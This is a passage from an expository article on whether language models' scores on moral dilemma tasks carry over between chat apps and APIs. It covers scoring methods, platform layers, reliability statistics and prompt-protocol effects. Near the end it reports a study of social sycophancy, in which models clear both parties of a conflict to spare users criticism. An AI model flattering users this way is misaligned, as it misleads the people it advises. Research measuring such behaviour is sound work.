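# Comparing language models on moral dilemma tasks across platforms

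## Moral dilemma tasks and what a platform adds to them

A moral dilemma task is a short description of a situation in which values conflict, followed by a question and a fixed way of answering it. Psychologists and philosophers wrote the best-known ones for people. Researchers now also give them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compare the scores to find out which model judges most strictly, gives the most weight to the number of lives at stake, or comes closest to human answers.

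Nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can test them in isolation. Other testers go through a platform, which consists of the provider, an access surface, any added instructions, the settings and the filters. The access surface is either a chat interface (an app or website) or an API (the programming interface that developers build on). A task transfers when a score or ranking obtained on one platform supports the same conclusion on another.

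*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a dilemma about Timmy, a software engineer who finds a bug that could expose the private data of many customers. Only he knows how to fix it, but he has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding. The respondent can answer that Timmy should attend the wedding, that he should fix the bug, or "can't decide".

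Suppose a researcher pastes this dilemma into two chatbots and gets "fix the bug" from one and "can't decide" from the other. The models may well differ, but there are other possible explanations. One provider's hidden instructions may discourage firm advice on personal matters. One app may have saved a note from an earlier chat saying that the researcher works in software, or it may have run a web search. The two models may have reasoned for different lengths before answering, or a filter may have blocked a first reply. The second chatbot might also return "fix the bug" on the next try, because models generate text partly at random.

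### Four kinds of task

Trolley problems are the simplest moral dilemma tasks. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. The tester asks for a yes or a no, and the score is the share of yes answers over many repetitions or variants. A model that answers yes in 18 of 20 runs of the trolley case and 4 of 20 runs of the footbridge case scores 0.9 and 0.2. Testers are often interested in the gap, here 0.7, because the number of deaths is the same in both cases and only the means differs. Yes-or-no scoring is coarse, though. If a model is about equally likely to answer yes or no, a trivial change can flip its answer, which then looks like a complete reversal.

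Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. Their paper, *The Moral Machine experiment*, reports 39.61 million decisions. The experiment varied nine factors at once: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, lawful crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and high or low social status.

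The score for each factor is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the probability that respondents spare characters with a given attribute, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varies. An AMCE of zero means that the attribute made no difference. For young over old, the human AMCE was 0.49. If every comparison sets young characters against old ones, the two probabilities add up to 1, so 0.49 means that people spared the young in roughly 75% of cases.

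Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put the scenarios to four models as text. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models with versions from 2023 and 2024, most of which answered "Case 1" or "Case 2" for 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. They then calculated each model's distance from the human values as the square root of the sum of the squared differences across the nine AMCEs. This distance increases whether a model exaggerates a human preference or reverses it. The GPT-4 versions of March 2023 to January 2024 exaggerated the human preference for sparing humans over pets, with an AMCE above 0.9 against a human value of 0.6. Google's older PaLM 2 scored −0.3 on group size, where people score 0.7, so it tended to spare the smaller group.

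Vignettes ask respondents to judge a single act rather than choose between two harms. *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) provides a standard set of short scenes, each showing one person breaking one kind of moral norm. The set is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment starts from quick intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity; later versions add liberty. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study with human participants, gives as examples a fairness item in which a boy jumps a queue because his friend works there and a sanctity item in which a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body. Respondents rate each act on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong".

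The result is a profile made up of an average score for each foundation. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave 90 vignettes to six chatbots, five times each and in five different orders. On a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4 averaged 2.98 for fairness and 1.30 for loyalty. Over all the vignettes, DeepSeek V-3 was the strictest at 2.69 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the mildest at 2.10. The study of pro-choice and pro-life women numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, which would make DeepSeek's average 3.69. Anyone comparing wrongness scores from two papers therefore has to check the numbering before attributing a difference to the platform.

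The Defining Issues Test scores a respondent's reasons, using a method the psychologist James Rest based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. In Stages 1 and 2 people think about punishment and self-interest, in Stages 3 and 4 about approval, rules and social order, and in Stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called post-conventional, about rights and principles that can override the rules. The respondent reads a dilemma, picks a resolution, rates 12 statements for importance and then ranks the top four. In Timmy's dilemma, one statement is about whether his employer will fire him over the bug, and another is about whether he should follow his conscience and his loyalty to a friend (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*).

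The main result is the P-score. A statement earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth, but only if it expresses Stage 5 or 6 reasoning. The tester adds up the points and multiplies by 10. Tanmay and colleagues give an example in which a model ranks statements 12, 7, 3 and 9, and only 12 and 3 are post-conventional:

| Rank | Statement | Stage 5 or 6? | Points |
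|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Yes | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | No | 0 |

The sum is 6 and the P-score is 60.

A model that ranked statements at random would score 30.56 on average across the nine dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues used. In three of the dilemmas, 3 of the 12 statements belong to Stage 5 or 6, so each of the four ranks has a 3 in 12 chance of holding one, and the expected score is 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 3/12, or 25. The other six dilemmas have 4 such statements, which gives 33.33. In their 2023 tests, GPT-3 scored 29.84, about what random ranking would give, and it often picked the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 55.68. In surveys, college students and average adults score between 40 and 46, and graduate students between 53 and 63.

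The P-score doesn't depend on which resolution a chatbot chooses. One chatbot could say Timmy should go to the wedding and another that he should work instead, and both could score 60. A higher score is also not clearly better, since critics have long argued that Kohlberg's stages favour individualistic cultures and leave out the role of intuition in moral judgment.

### The layers of a platform

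Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven chatbot systems with the matching APIs between March and May 2026. To interpret the results they divided the path of a request into nine layers. The ones that bear most on a moral question are these:

| Layer | Through a chat interface | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden text from the provider | None by default; the developer can write one |
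| Memory and past chats | The tester can switch off the visible features and start a new chat | Only what the tester sends |
| Tools such as web search | May start automatically | None unless the tester asks for them |
| Model version | A name in a menu | A model identifier, with or without a date |
| Reasoning setting | A choice between menu entries | A level or a budget, on models that offer one |
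| Sampling | The provider chooses | The tester sets it where the provider allows |
| Output filter | Possible and hidden | A raw reply, though earlier filtering is possible |

A system prompt contains instructions that the model receives before the user's message. If it discourages taking sides on contested questions, a trolley score can fall without any change in the model. Testers can try to imitate the chat interface by pasting its system prompt into an API request, but the provider keeps the original hidden. Wang and colleagues used publicly circulated copies and warned that these may be incomplete or out of date.

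Memory adds material about the user. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, asked 15 volunteers to put psychological questionnaires to the chat apps they had used for over six months, and report some correlation between the apps' answers and the volunteers' own. The study is a small pilot and the questionnaires were not moral dilemmas, but a dilemma typed into a well-used account reaches the model with the same kind of material about the user. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and opened a clean browser profile for each trial, but they could not rule out that a provider uses other signals from the session. Tools were harder to control. They switched them off in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they added a request to the prompt not to use it.

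Testers take the model version for granted more often than any other layer. An API identifier may be a snapshot, which is a fixed version and usually carries a date, or an alias, whose underlying version the provider can change. Wang and colleagues matched the menu entry GPT 5.4 Thinking to the snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and GPT 5.3 Instant to the alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Both matches are informed guesses, because providers do not generally disclose which version produced a reply in the app. A provider may also route different accounts or requests to different variants, which testers cannot see through the app or the API.

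The reasoning setting controls how much intermediate text a model produces before it answers. The same model at two settings can look like two different models. Gemini's app listed "Fast" and "Thinking" versions of Gemini 3 Flash, but the closest API match for both was the same identifier, with the thinking level set to low for "Fast" and high for "Thinking".

Sampling turns the model's probabilities into words. Its main control is temperature, which sets how far the answers spread beyond the most probable one. Oliver and colleagues used the public chat apps for their vignettes and report that they set temperature to 0. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the provider chooses the sampling values in a chat interface. Unless the six apps gave Oliver and colleagues a control that ordinary users lack, the temperature in their study is best treated as unknown.

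The last thing a platform can add is a content filter. Rest's original test has a dilemma about a doctor who could give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. Tanmay and colleagues dropped it because most of their models returned no answer, presumably because of the providers' content policies. A refusal, or a reply that picks none of the options, may come from the model's training or from a separate filter around it, and the text seldom shows which.

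An API gives a tester more control, while a chat interface includes the layers that ordinary users encounter. Wang and colleagues found that scores differed between the two, and copying the settings that the API exposes did not reliably remove the difference.

### Three strengths of transfer

In the most demanding kind of transfer, absolute scores stay the same, so a model with a P-score of 55 through the API also scores 55 in the app, within sampling error. In a weaker kind, the models keep the same ranking. In a third, the qualitative conclusion still holds, for instance that every model tested prefers to spare humans over pets.

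Invented P-scores for three models show how they come apart:

| Model | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 25 |

Each model loses 15 points in the chat interface, so no absolute score transfers, but the ranking stays the same. The conclusion that all three models beat random ranking no longer holds, because C has dropped below 30.56. A conclusion can also transfer when the ranking does not. Three models might all favour humans over pets on both platforms, even if the one with the strongest preference on the first has the weakest on the second. Researchers who claim transfer therefore have to specify whether they tested absolute scores, rankings or conclusions.

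Wang and colleagues compare rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. When two adjacent models swap places, S is 2, which lowers the correlation to 0.5 in a list of three but only to 0.99 in a list of ten. Many comparisons of chatbots cover only a handful of models, so a single swap between two that are nearly equal can make a ranking look very unstable.

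### Telling a difference from noise

Even on a single platform, verdicts change from run to run, and a comparison between platforms has to allow for that.

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the tester changes one feature of the test. For example, if a model judges 200 dilemmas and 30 of its verdicts change when the tester reverses the order of the answer options, the flip rate is 15%.

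Some of those 30 verdicts would have changed anyway. The noise floor is the share that changes when the tester repeats the identical test. If 16 of the 200 verdicts differ on a plain repeat, the noise floor is 8%, and only about 7 of the 15 points can be attributed to the new order. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, and measured a noise floor of 4 to 13%, depending on the model. Small edits to irrelevant details flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which mostly falls within that range and so is weak evidence of fragility.

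The noise floor and the flip rate need the same counting rule. Suppose a model answers yes to a dilemma 90% of the time. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while three runs will fail to all agree 27% of the time. A tester who takes the noise floor from triple runs and the flip rate from single pairs will therefore overestimate the noise and underestimate the effect.

Test–retest reliability measures how far repeated runs agree. Wang and colleagues define it as the chance that two runs on the same item give the same result. If five runs give four yes answers and one no, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, so the reliability is 0.6. For ratings on a scale, Oliver and colleagues use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between vignettes. If the vignettes contribute a variance of 0.9 and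 the repetitions 0.3, the correlation is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. In their study, the correlation ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4.

Papers use "test–retest reliability" for both the rate at which a model repeats its ratings and the intraclass correlation, but the two are not interchangeable. A model that rates nearly every vignette "somewhat wrong" will repeat its ratings almost perfectly, yet its intraclass correlation can be close to zero because its ratings barely vary between vignettes.

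Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Its formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two platforms judge the same 100 acts, each calls 80 of them permissible, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each platform assigned "permissible" at random 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of acts by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each platform had called only half the acts permissible, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

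The number of possible answers also matters. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared two ways of laying out the same question, the verdicts agreed in only 67.6% of cases, yet kappa was 0.55. Their models chose among five verdicts, so chance alone would produce far fewer matches than with a yes-or-no question.

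## The case that a standard task can be carried across platforms

Psychologists compare people by giving them the same items, in the same words, with the same answer scale, so a difference in scores can't come from the test itself. Researchers who expect moral dilemma tasks to transfer across platforms apply this reasoning to language models. If ChatGPT and Gemini receive identical text and answer differently, the difference should come from the models.

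### The argument from human testing

Standard items have also been tested on people. Clifford and colleagues checked that people could tell which moral foundation each of their vignettes violates, and they kept the scenes similar in structure and complexity. A gap between someone's Loyalty and Sanctity scores is therefore unlikely to arise because one set of vignettes is harder to read.

A long test also averages out much of the random variation in a chatbot's ratings. Suppose a chatbot's rating of a single vignette varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the 0-to-4 wrongness scale. If the errors are independent, the average over n vignettes has a standard deviation of 0.6/√n, which is about 0.06 for 90 vignettes. A gap of half a point between two chatbots would then be unlikely to arise by chance.

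However, averaging only removes errors that differ from item to item. If a provider's system prompt makes every rating 0.3 points milder, the average will also be 0.3 points milder, whether the test has 90 vignettes or 9,000. Errors can also be partly shared, for example when a tester enters all the vignettes in one long chat, because the model processes its earlier answers along with each new question. If the errors on any two vignettes have a correlation of r, and each has a standard deviation of s, the variance of the average is s²(r + (1 − r)/n), which never falls below s²r. With s = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the average over 90 vignettes has a standard deviation of 0.2, about three times the figure for independent errors.

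A defender of transfer could answer that many conclusions depend on the differences between scores rather than their level. If a system prompt lowers all ratings equally, the chatbot's Fairness average still exceeds its Loyalty average by the same amount. An instruction would change these differences only if it affected some topics more than others, for instance by discouraging judgments about sexual behaviour.

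Even with human test-takers, though, psychologists don't assume that scores are comparable. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (2020) treats whether a student would get the same score on another form of the test or under different conditions as a fundamental question. ACT (2020), the organisation behind a US college admissions test, describes "mode effects", in which scores are higher on paper than online or the other way round. The professional standards it cites call for a sound rationale and, where possible, evidence that scores can be interpreted the same way in the new mode. A chat interface and an API can differ more than paper and screen do, since a system prompt adds text that can affect the answer.

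Some evidence suggests that models answer standard items about as consistently as people do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, tests of sexism, racism and morality. For morality they used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general principles rather than single acts. They rephrased the items without changing the meaning, counted how many answers stayed the same, and compared the results with those of 150 Americans who answered both versions. Most models were within the human range, but reversing the order of the answer scale changed many more of their answers than rephrasing did.

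The tests were much worse at predicting what the models did. Jung and colleagues also asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure, and had GPT-4o judge whether the advice upheld each foundation. Questionnaire scores correlated weakly at best with the advice. A test validated on people may therefore not measure the same thing in a chatbot, even on a single platform.

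### What repetition can establish

In a study published in January 2026, Oliver and colleagues applied the standard-test approach to six chatbots. They typed the 90 vignettes into the public chat apps for GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3. Newer models have since replaced all six. In an opening prompt, the researchers told each model that it was taking part in an observational study of ethical decision-making and that its responses should reflect consistent, learned patterns of moral reasoning. The model then rated each act and justified the rating in one sentence.

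The researchers ran the five rounds, or blocks, within five hours on clean accounts, and showed all six models the vignettes in the same five orders. Each model gave 450 ratings, for a total of 2,700. The paper says in one place that there were 2,700 per model, but this must be an error, because elsewhere it reports 450 justifications per model, and the statistical tests are consistent with a total of 2,700.

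| Chatbot | Cronbach's alpha | ICC, all vignettes | Lowest ICC for one foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .943 | .767 | .399 (Authority) |
| Claude | .941 | .760 | .549 (Authority) |
| Grok 3 | .940 | .758 | .378 (Authority) |
| DeepSeek V-3 | .931 | .731 | .375 (Loyalty) |
| Mistral | .917 | .689 | .286 (Liberty) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .836 | .505 | .049 (Loyalty) |

ICC stands for intraclass correlation. Cronbach's alpha normally measures whether the items of a test agree across a sample of people. Jung and colleagues left it out of their study because it is unclear what a sample of individuals would be for a language model. Oliver and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the five blocks as the items and the vignettes as the respondents, so their alpha measures how reliable the average of the five blocks is.

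Used this way, alpha adds no evidence beyond the ICC, because it can be calculated from the ICC. For five blocks, alpha equals 5 × ICC / (1 + 4 × ICC). GPT-4's ICC of .767 gives .943, which is its published alpha, and the formula also reproduces the other five values. Alpha is the reliability of the average of five runs, so a tester who plans to run the vignettes once should expect the single-run reliability in the ICC column.

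Both statistics are also unaffected by uniform shifts. If a chatbot had rated every act half a point more harshly in the third block, neither value would have changed, because both depend only on how the vignettes are rated relative to one another. High values are therefore evidence that a chatbot orders the acts consistently, and weaker evidence that its average score is stable.

Some subscales had low reliability. The ICC for Sanctity ranged from .60 to .90, but Gemini's was .218 for Authority, .170 for Liberty and .049 for Loyalty. Either Gemini's ratings of each Loyalty violation varied a great deal, or it rated all the violations as about equally wrong. Its average Loyalty score of 1.42 might still be repeatable, but a list of the Loyalty violations it judged most harshly would probably be different the next day.

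Oliver and colleagues describe their alpha as parallel-forms consistency. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which sets out a framework for psychological research on language models, uses "parallel forms" for prompts that differ in wording but have the same meaning. Oliver and colleagues changed the order but, as they acknowledge, did not systematically vary the wording, so they measured test–retest reliability over an afternoon.

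A score must be repeatable to carry across platforms, because one that changes on every run could match a score from another platform only by luck. Repeatability isn't enough, though, because a provider's system prompt stays in place from block to block and affects the ratings in the same way all five times. The ICC could be .77 both in the app and through the API even if the average scores differed. In this study each model appeared on only one platform, so a difference between models could come from the models, the platforms, or both. Oliver and colleagues accept that hidden system prompts may have shaped some of their results.

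Oliver and colleagues don't explain how they set the temperature to 0 in public chat apps, and the doubt about this setting makes their results harder to interpret. If the temperature was 0, most of Gemini's inconsistency would have to come from the new order of the vignettes and from its own earlier answers in the chat. If it was the provider's default, random sampling could account for much of the inconsistency. A tester who wanted steadier ratings would need to fix the order of the vignettes at temperature 0, but collect more runs at the default setting.

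### Identical questions, different products

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, followed the human procedure even more closely. They gave ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet (apparently version 3.5) 12 dilemmas from earlier studies with Iranian bilinguals, keeping the original wording, options and rating scales. They used the web interfaces at default settings. If a model declined to answer, they sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options.

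ChatGPT and Claude mostly made the same choices when they had to pick an option. Both would divert a trolley but not push a man off a footbridge, and both refused to keep money from a lost wallet, to lie on a résumé or to have lunch with a judge to win a case. They disagreed about a hospital director whose son will die of COVID-19 unless transferred to a better-equipped hospital, where he may infect nurses who would survive. ChatGPT approved the transfer, but Claude did not, citing public health.

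Their ratings differed more. In six of the dilemmas, each chatbot rated three options from 1 ("not at all moral") to 7 ("very moral"). Claude's rating was higher than ChatGPT's for 14 of the 18 options and lower for none. ChatGPT's average rating was 2.0 and Claude's was 3.2. For example, ChatGPT gave a 3 and Claude a 6 to swerving off the road and killing an elderly woman to save a mother and her two children.

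Random variation is an unlikely explanation for a difference that always runs in the same direction, even though the researchers report only one rating per option. The two products seem to use the scale differently, but the underlying models may not. Claude's ratings were on average closer to the midpoint of 4, which could be the result of a hidden instruction to give balanced answers on controversial questions. Testing more dilemmas would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't reveal its cause. Finding the cause would require putting the same questions to both models outside their apps.

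Relying on single answers is a bigger problem when comparing individual choices. Barabadi and colleagues later compared the answers with those of newer versions and found that 82.4% of choices matched between ChatGPT 4 and 5, and 70.6% between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, which would fit 14 and 12 matches out of 17. The original test wasn't repeated with the same versions to show how much their answers vary, so some of the mismatches may have nothing to do with the version. The disagreement about the hospital transfer could also disappear on a second try.

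### Patterns that recur through the API

If the chat apps' system prompts caused the differences between products, those differences should shrink or change when testers use the APIs, which add no system prompt by default. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used APIs to give 116 of Clifford and colleagues' scenarios to 21 models from six providers. Each scenario was sent in a separate request with the provider's default settings, so a model's earlier answers were not in its context.

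Kirgis used each model's ratings to place it on a two-dimensional map, with models that had similar rating profiles close together. The horizontal axis mainly reflected how severely a model rated Loyalty violations, and the vertical axis mainly reflected a trade-off of Sanctity against Fairness and Liberty. Models from the same provider tended to cluster. The clearest cluster contained OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rated disloyalty especially leniently.

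Hidden chat instructions are unlikely to have caused these clusters, which counts in favour of transfer. The providers' default settings might still have contributed, and so might the scoring, because Kirgis did not score all the models in the same way. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most probable ratings by its probability and added the results, without rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, many repeated answers would average 2.7, but the second method gives 2.6.

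This method can therefore make a model look slightly more lenient, and OpenAI's models stood out as lenient on Loyalty. But the method can't be the whole explanation, because the xAI models received the same scoring and landed closer to the human average, well away from OpenAI's. The OpenAI cluster also appears to include o3-mini, a reasoning model that Kirgis scored by averaging ten answers. Differences in training are a more plausible cause. Kirgis suggests fine-tuning and human feedback, but adds that the study can't establish where the differences arise.

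The studies by Kirgis and by Oliver and colleagues provide better evidence for transfer together than either does alone. They used scenarios from the same collection, one through APIs and the other through chat apps, and both tested DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. In the chat apps, all six models rated violations of Care and Fairness as more wrong than violations of Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. The gap ranged from 0.53 points (Grok 3) to 0.93 points (Claude). Through the APIs, models on average judged violations of Care, Fairness and Liberty more severely than the Americans surveyed by Clifford and colleagues did, and violations of Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity less severely. *The Morality of Probability* (2025) also reports "strikingly consistent value biases" in six American and Chinese models across 18 other dilemmas. Platform settings could produce the same leaning everywhere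 only by coincidence or if every provider gave very similar instructions.

But the scenarios themselves could produce part of this pattern. Kirgis found that models rank the foundations in roughly the same order as people. One of the Loyalty scenes has an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and almost any respondent would rate that as less serious than cruelty. A gap that nearly everyone shows will appear on every platform, so it is weak evidence about the models. Kirgis removed this effect by subtracting the average human rating from the model's rating of each scenario, and the models were still lenient about Loyalty. Oliver and colleagues compared raw ratings, so their gaps of 0.53 to 0.93 points reflect both the chatbots' leanings and the severity of the acts.

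## The case that a score belongs to the model and the test protocol together

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that a model's answer to a dilemma depends partly on how the question is asked, an effect they call "moral scaffolding". The scaffolding is the structure of the task: the answer labels, the order in which the model gives its verdict and its reasons, and where the instructions appear. Most researchers put each dilemma to a model in one fixed way and treat the score as a fact about the model. If van Nuenen and Sachdeva are right, a claim such as "Claude blames the narrator in 30% of cases" is incomplete without the test protocol.

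This matters for transfer because testers often have to change the protocol when they change platforms. Through an API, they can put the instructions in the system prompt and the dilemma in the user's message. In a chat app, they usually type both into one message, and someone who just wants advice types no instructions.

### A test with everyday conflicts

The study used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded, judged each post at a temperature of 0.4. Each model chose one of five verdicts (narrator at fault, other party at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, or more information needed) and added a paragraph of explanation.

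A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail or added one. Two changed the point of view. One of these retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang. The other six added a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found the core conflict intact in all of them, although one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

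The four models made 35,268 judgments of the original posts over three runs, and 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. A verdict on a rewrite counted as a flip if it differed from the majority verdict on the original post in those three runs.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the protocol instead of the story. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt, or sent the post without any instructions. In the last case, the models wrote free-form advice, and another model sorted it into the five verdicts. The table gives the flip rates from both experiments. The three protocol columns use 100 unaltered posts per model.

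| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free-form advice | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 8.3% |

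### Changes to the story

The low flip rate for surface edits supports the view that scores transfer between platforms. Averaged over the four models, these edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, below the average noise floor of 8.3%. If a minor detail such as the weather changed a model's verdict, any stray difference in the text could explain a difference between two platforms.

That comparison slightly overstates the noise, because the noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of three. If a model gives one of two verdicts 90% of the time, its noise floor would be 27%, but a new verdict would differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. Measuring both the same way would lower the noise floor, so surface edits probably have a real effect of a few points. Even without that correction, GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3%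 exceeds the noise floor of 3.9%.

Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above the noise floor for every model. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% and first-person ones 21.3%. Many test items describe a stranger, while people who consult a chatbot write about themselves, so a model's score on those items may not predict how it answers these users.

However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted the question and the answer labels to each version of the story. In the original prompt, the question is whether the narrator is "the asshole", and the labels are the forum's acronyms. In the first-person version, the question is who is at fault. A model could consistently judge that someone was at fault without being an asshole, so some of these flips may come from the labels.

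The persuasive lines flipped 10.8% of verdicts. These flips are harder to interpret because the lines add information. If a narrator admits to having reacted this way before, a change of verdict may be reasonable. Other flips seem less reasonable. In one post, the narrator asks whether it was wrong to question a girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to give her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one, but all three blamed the narrator when the closing question changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

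### Changes to the request

Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt flipped 22.5%. Neither change adds facts about the dilemmas. Two research groups could therefore test the same model on the same dilemmas and report different scores.

The protocol also affected how often the models took sides. They blamed exactly one party in 71.0% of judgments under the original protocol, 67.2% when they explained first, and 78.8% when the instructions were in the system prompt.

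Changing the protocol altered nearly as many verdicts as changing the model. Pairs of models under the same protocol gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of posts. A single model under two protocols with fixed answer labels gave the same verdict on 71% to 78% of texts on average.

The two sets of figures come from different samples, though, and protocol changes would probably flip fewer verdicts in an ordinary mix of posts than they did in the protocol experiment. For that experiment, the researchers chose 1,200 texts, 100 originals and 1,100 rewrites, so that GPT-4.1's verdicts divided evenly between blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. Across all four protocols, 40.5% of the verdicts blaming the other party flipped, compared with about 80% of each other kind. If the four kinds are equally common, the average flip rate is 71%. If 55.6% of verdicts blame the other party,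 as in the full collection, and the rest divide evenly, it falls to 58%.

### Equal and unequal shifts

A change of protocol can move every score without disturbing a ranking. Suppose a tester measures how often two models blame the narrator, first with the instructions in the user's message and then with the instructions in the system prompt. These invented figures show two possible results:

| Model | User's message | System prompt, equal shift | System prompt, unequal shift |
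|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 48% |

If a change of protocol shifts both models' scores equally, model A stays 10 points ahead. If A gains 2 points and B gains 18, B overtakes A. Statisticians call this unequal shift an interaction between model and protocol.

A model's score can be written as m + p + d, where m is the model's own level, p is the shift that the protocol gives every model, and d is the extra shift specific to this model under this protocol. The shared shift p cancels when two models are compared, so the gap between models A and B is (m_A − m_B) + (d_A − d_B). The ranking reverses only if d_A − d_B has the opposite sign to m_A − m_B and is larger in size. A tester who uses a single protocol can't separate m from d, however many dilemmas the test contains.

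An interaction can't be inferred from flip rates alone, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 39 of 100 verdicts change. The share of narrators blamed rises by one percentage point if 20 verdicts move towards blame and 19 move away, but by 39 points if all of them move towards blame. The flip rate therefore sets an upper limit on the shift in a score but doesn't determine its size or direction.

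Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found that the effect of the access surface differed between models. They gave dilemmas from the same Reddit forum to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested for social sycophancy, the tendency to spare users criticism they deserve. In one of their four measures, the models judged 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each party's side, and a model counted as sycophantic if it cleared both narrators. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% in the chat interface, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat interface.

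Pooling all four measures gives these rates:

| Model | API | Rank | Chat interface | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 1 | 60.5% | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 2 | 81.6% | 1 |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 3 | 57.4% | 4 |
| Claude | 45.4% | 4 | 63.8% | 2 |

Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is exactly 0. That figure is rough because it covers only four models, and the pooled rates mix different behaviours. Still, random variation probably didn't cause the underlying differences, because Klem and Peters ran every prompt three times in the chat interfaces, and in 15 of 16 comparisons with the API all three runs led to the same statistical conclusion. Their design doesn't isolate which part of the platform caused the shifts, but the providers' hidden system prompts are one possible cause.

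### Moving the instructions

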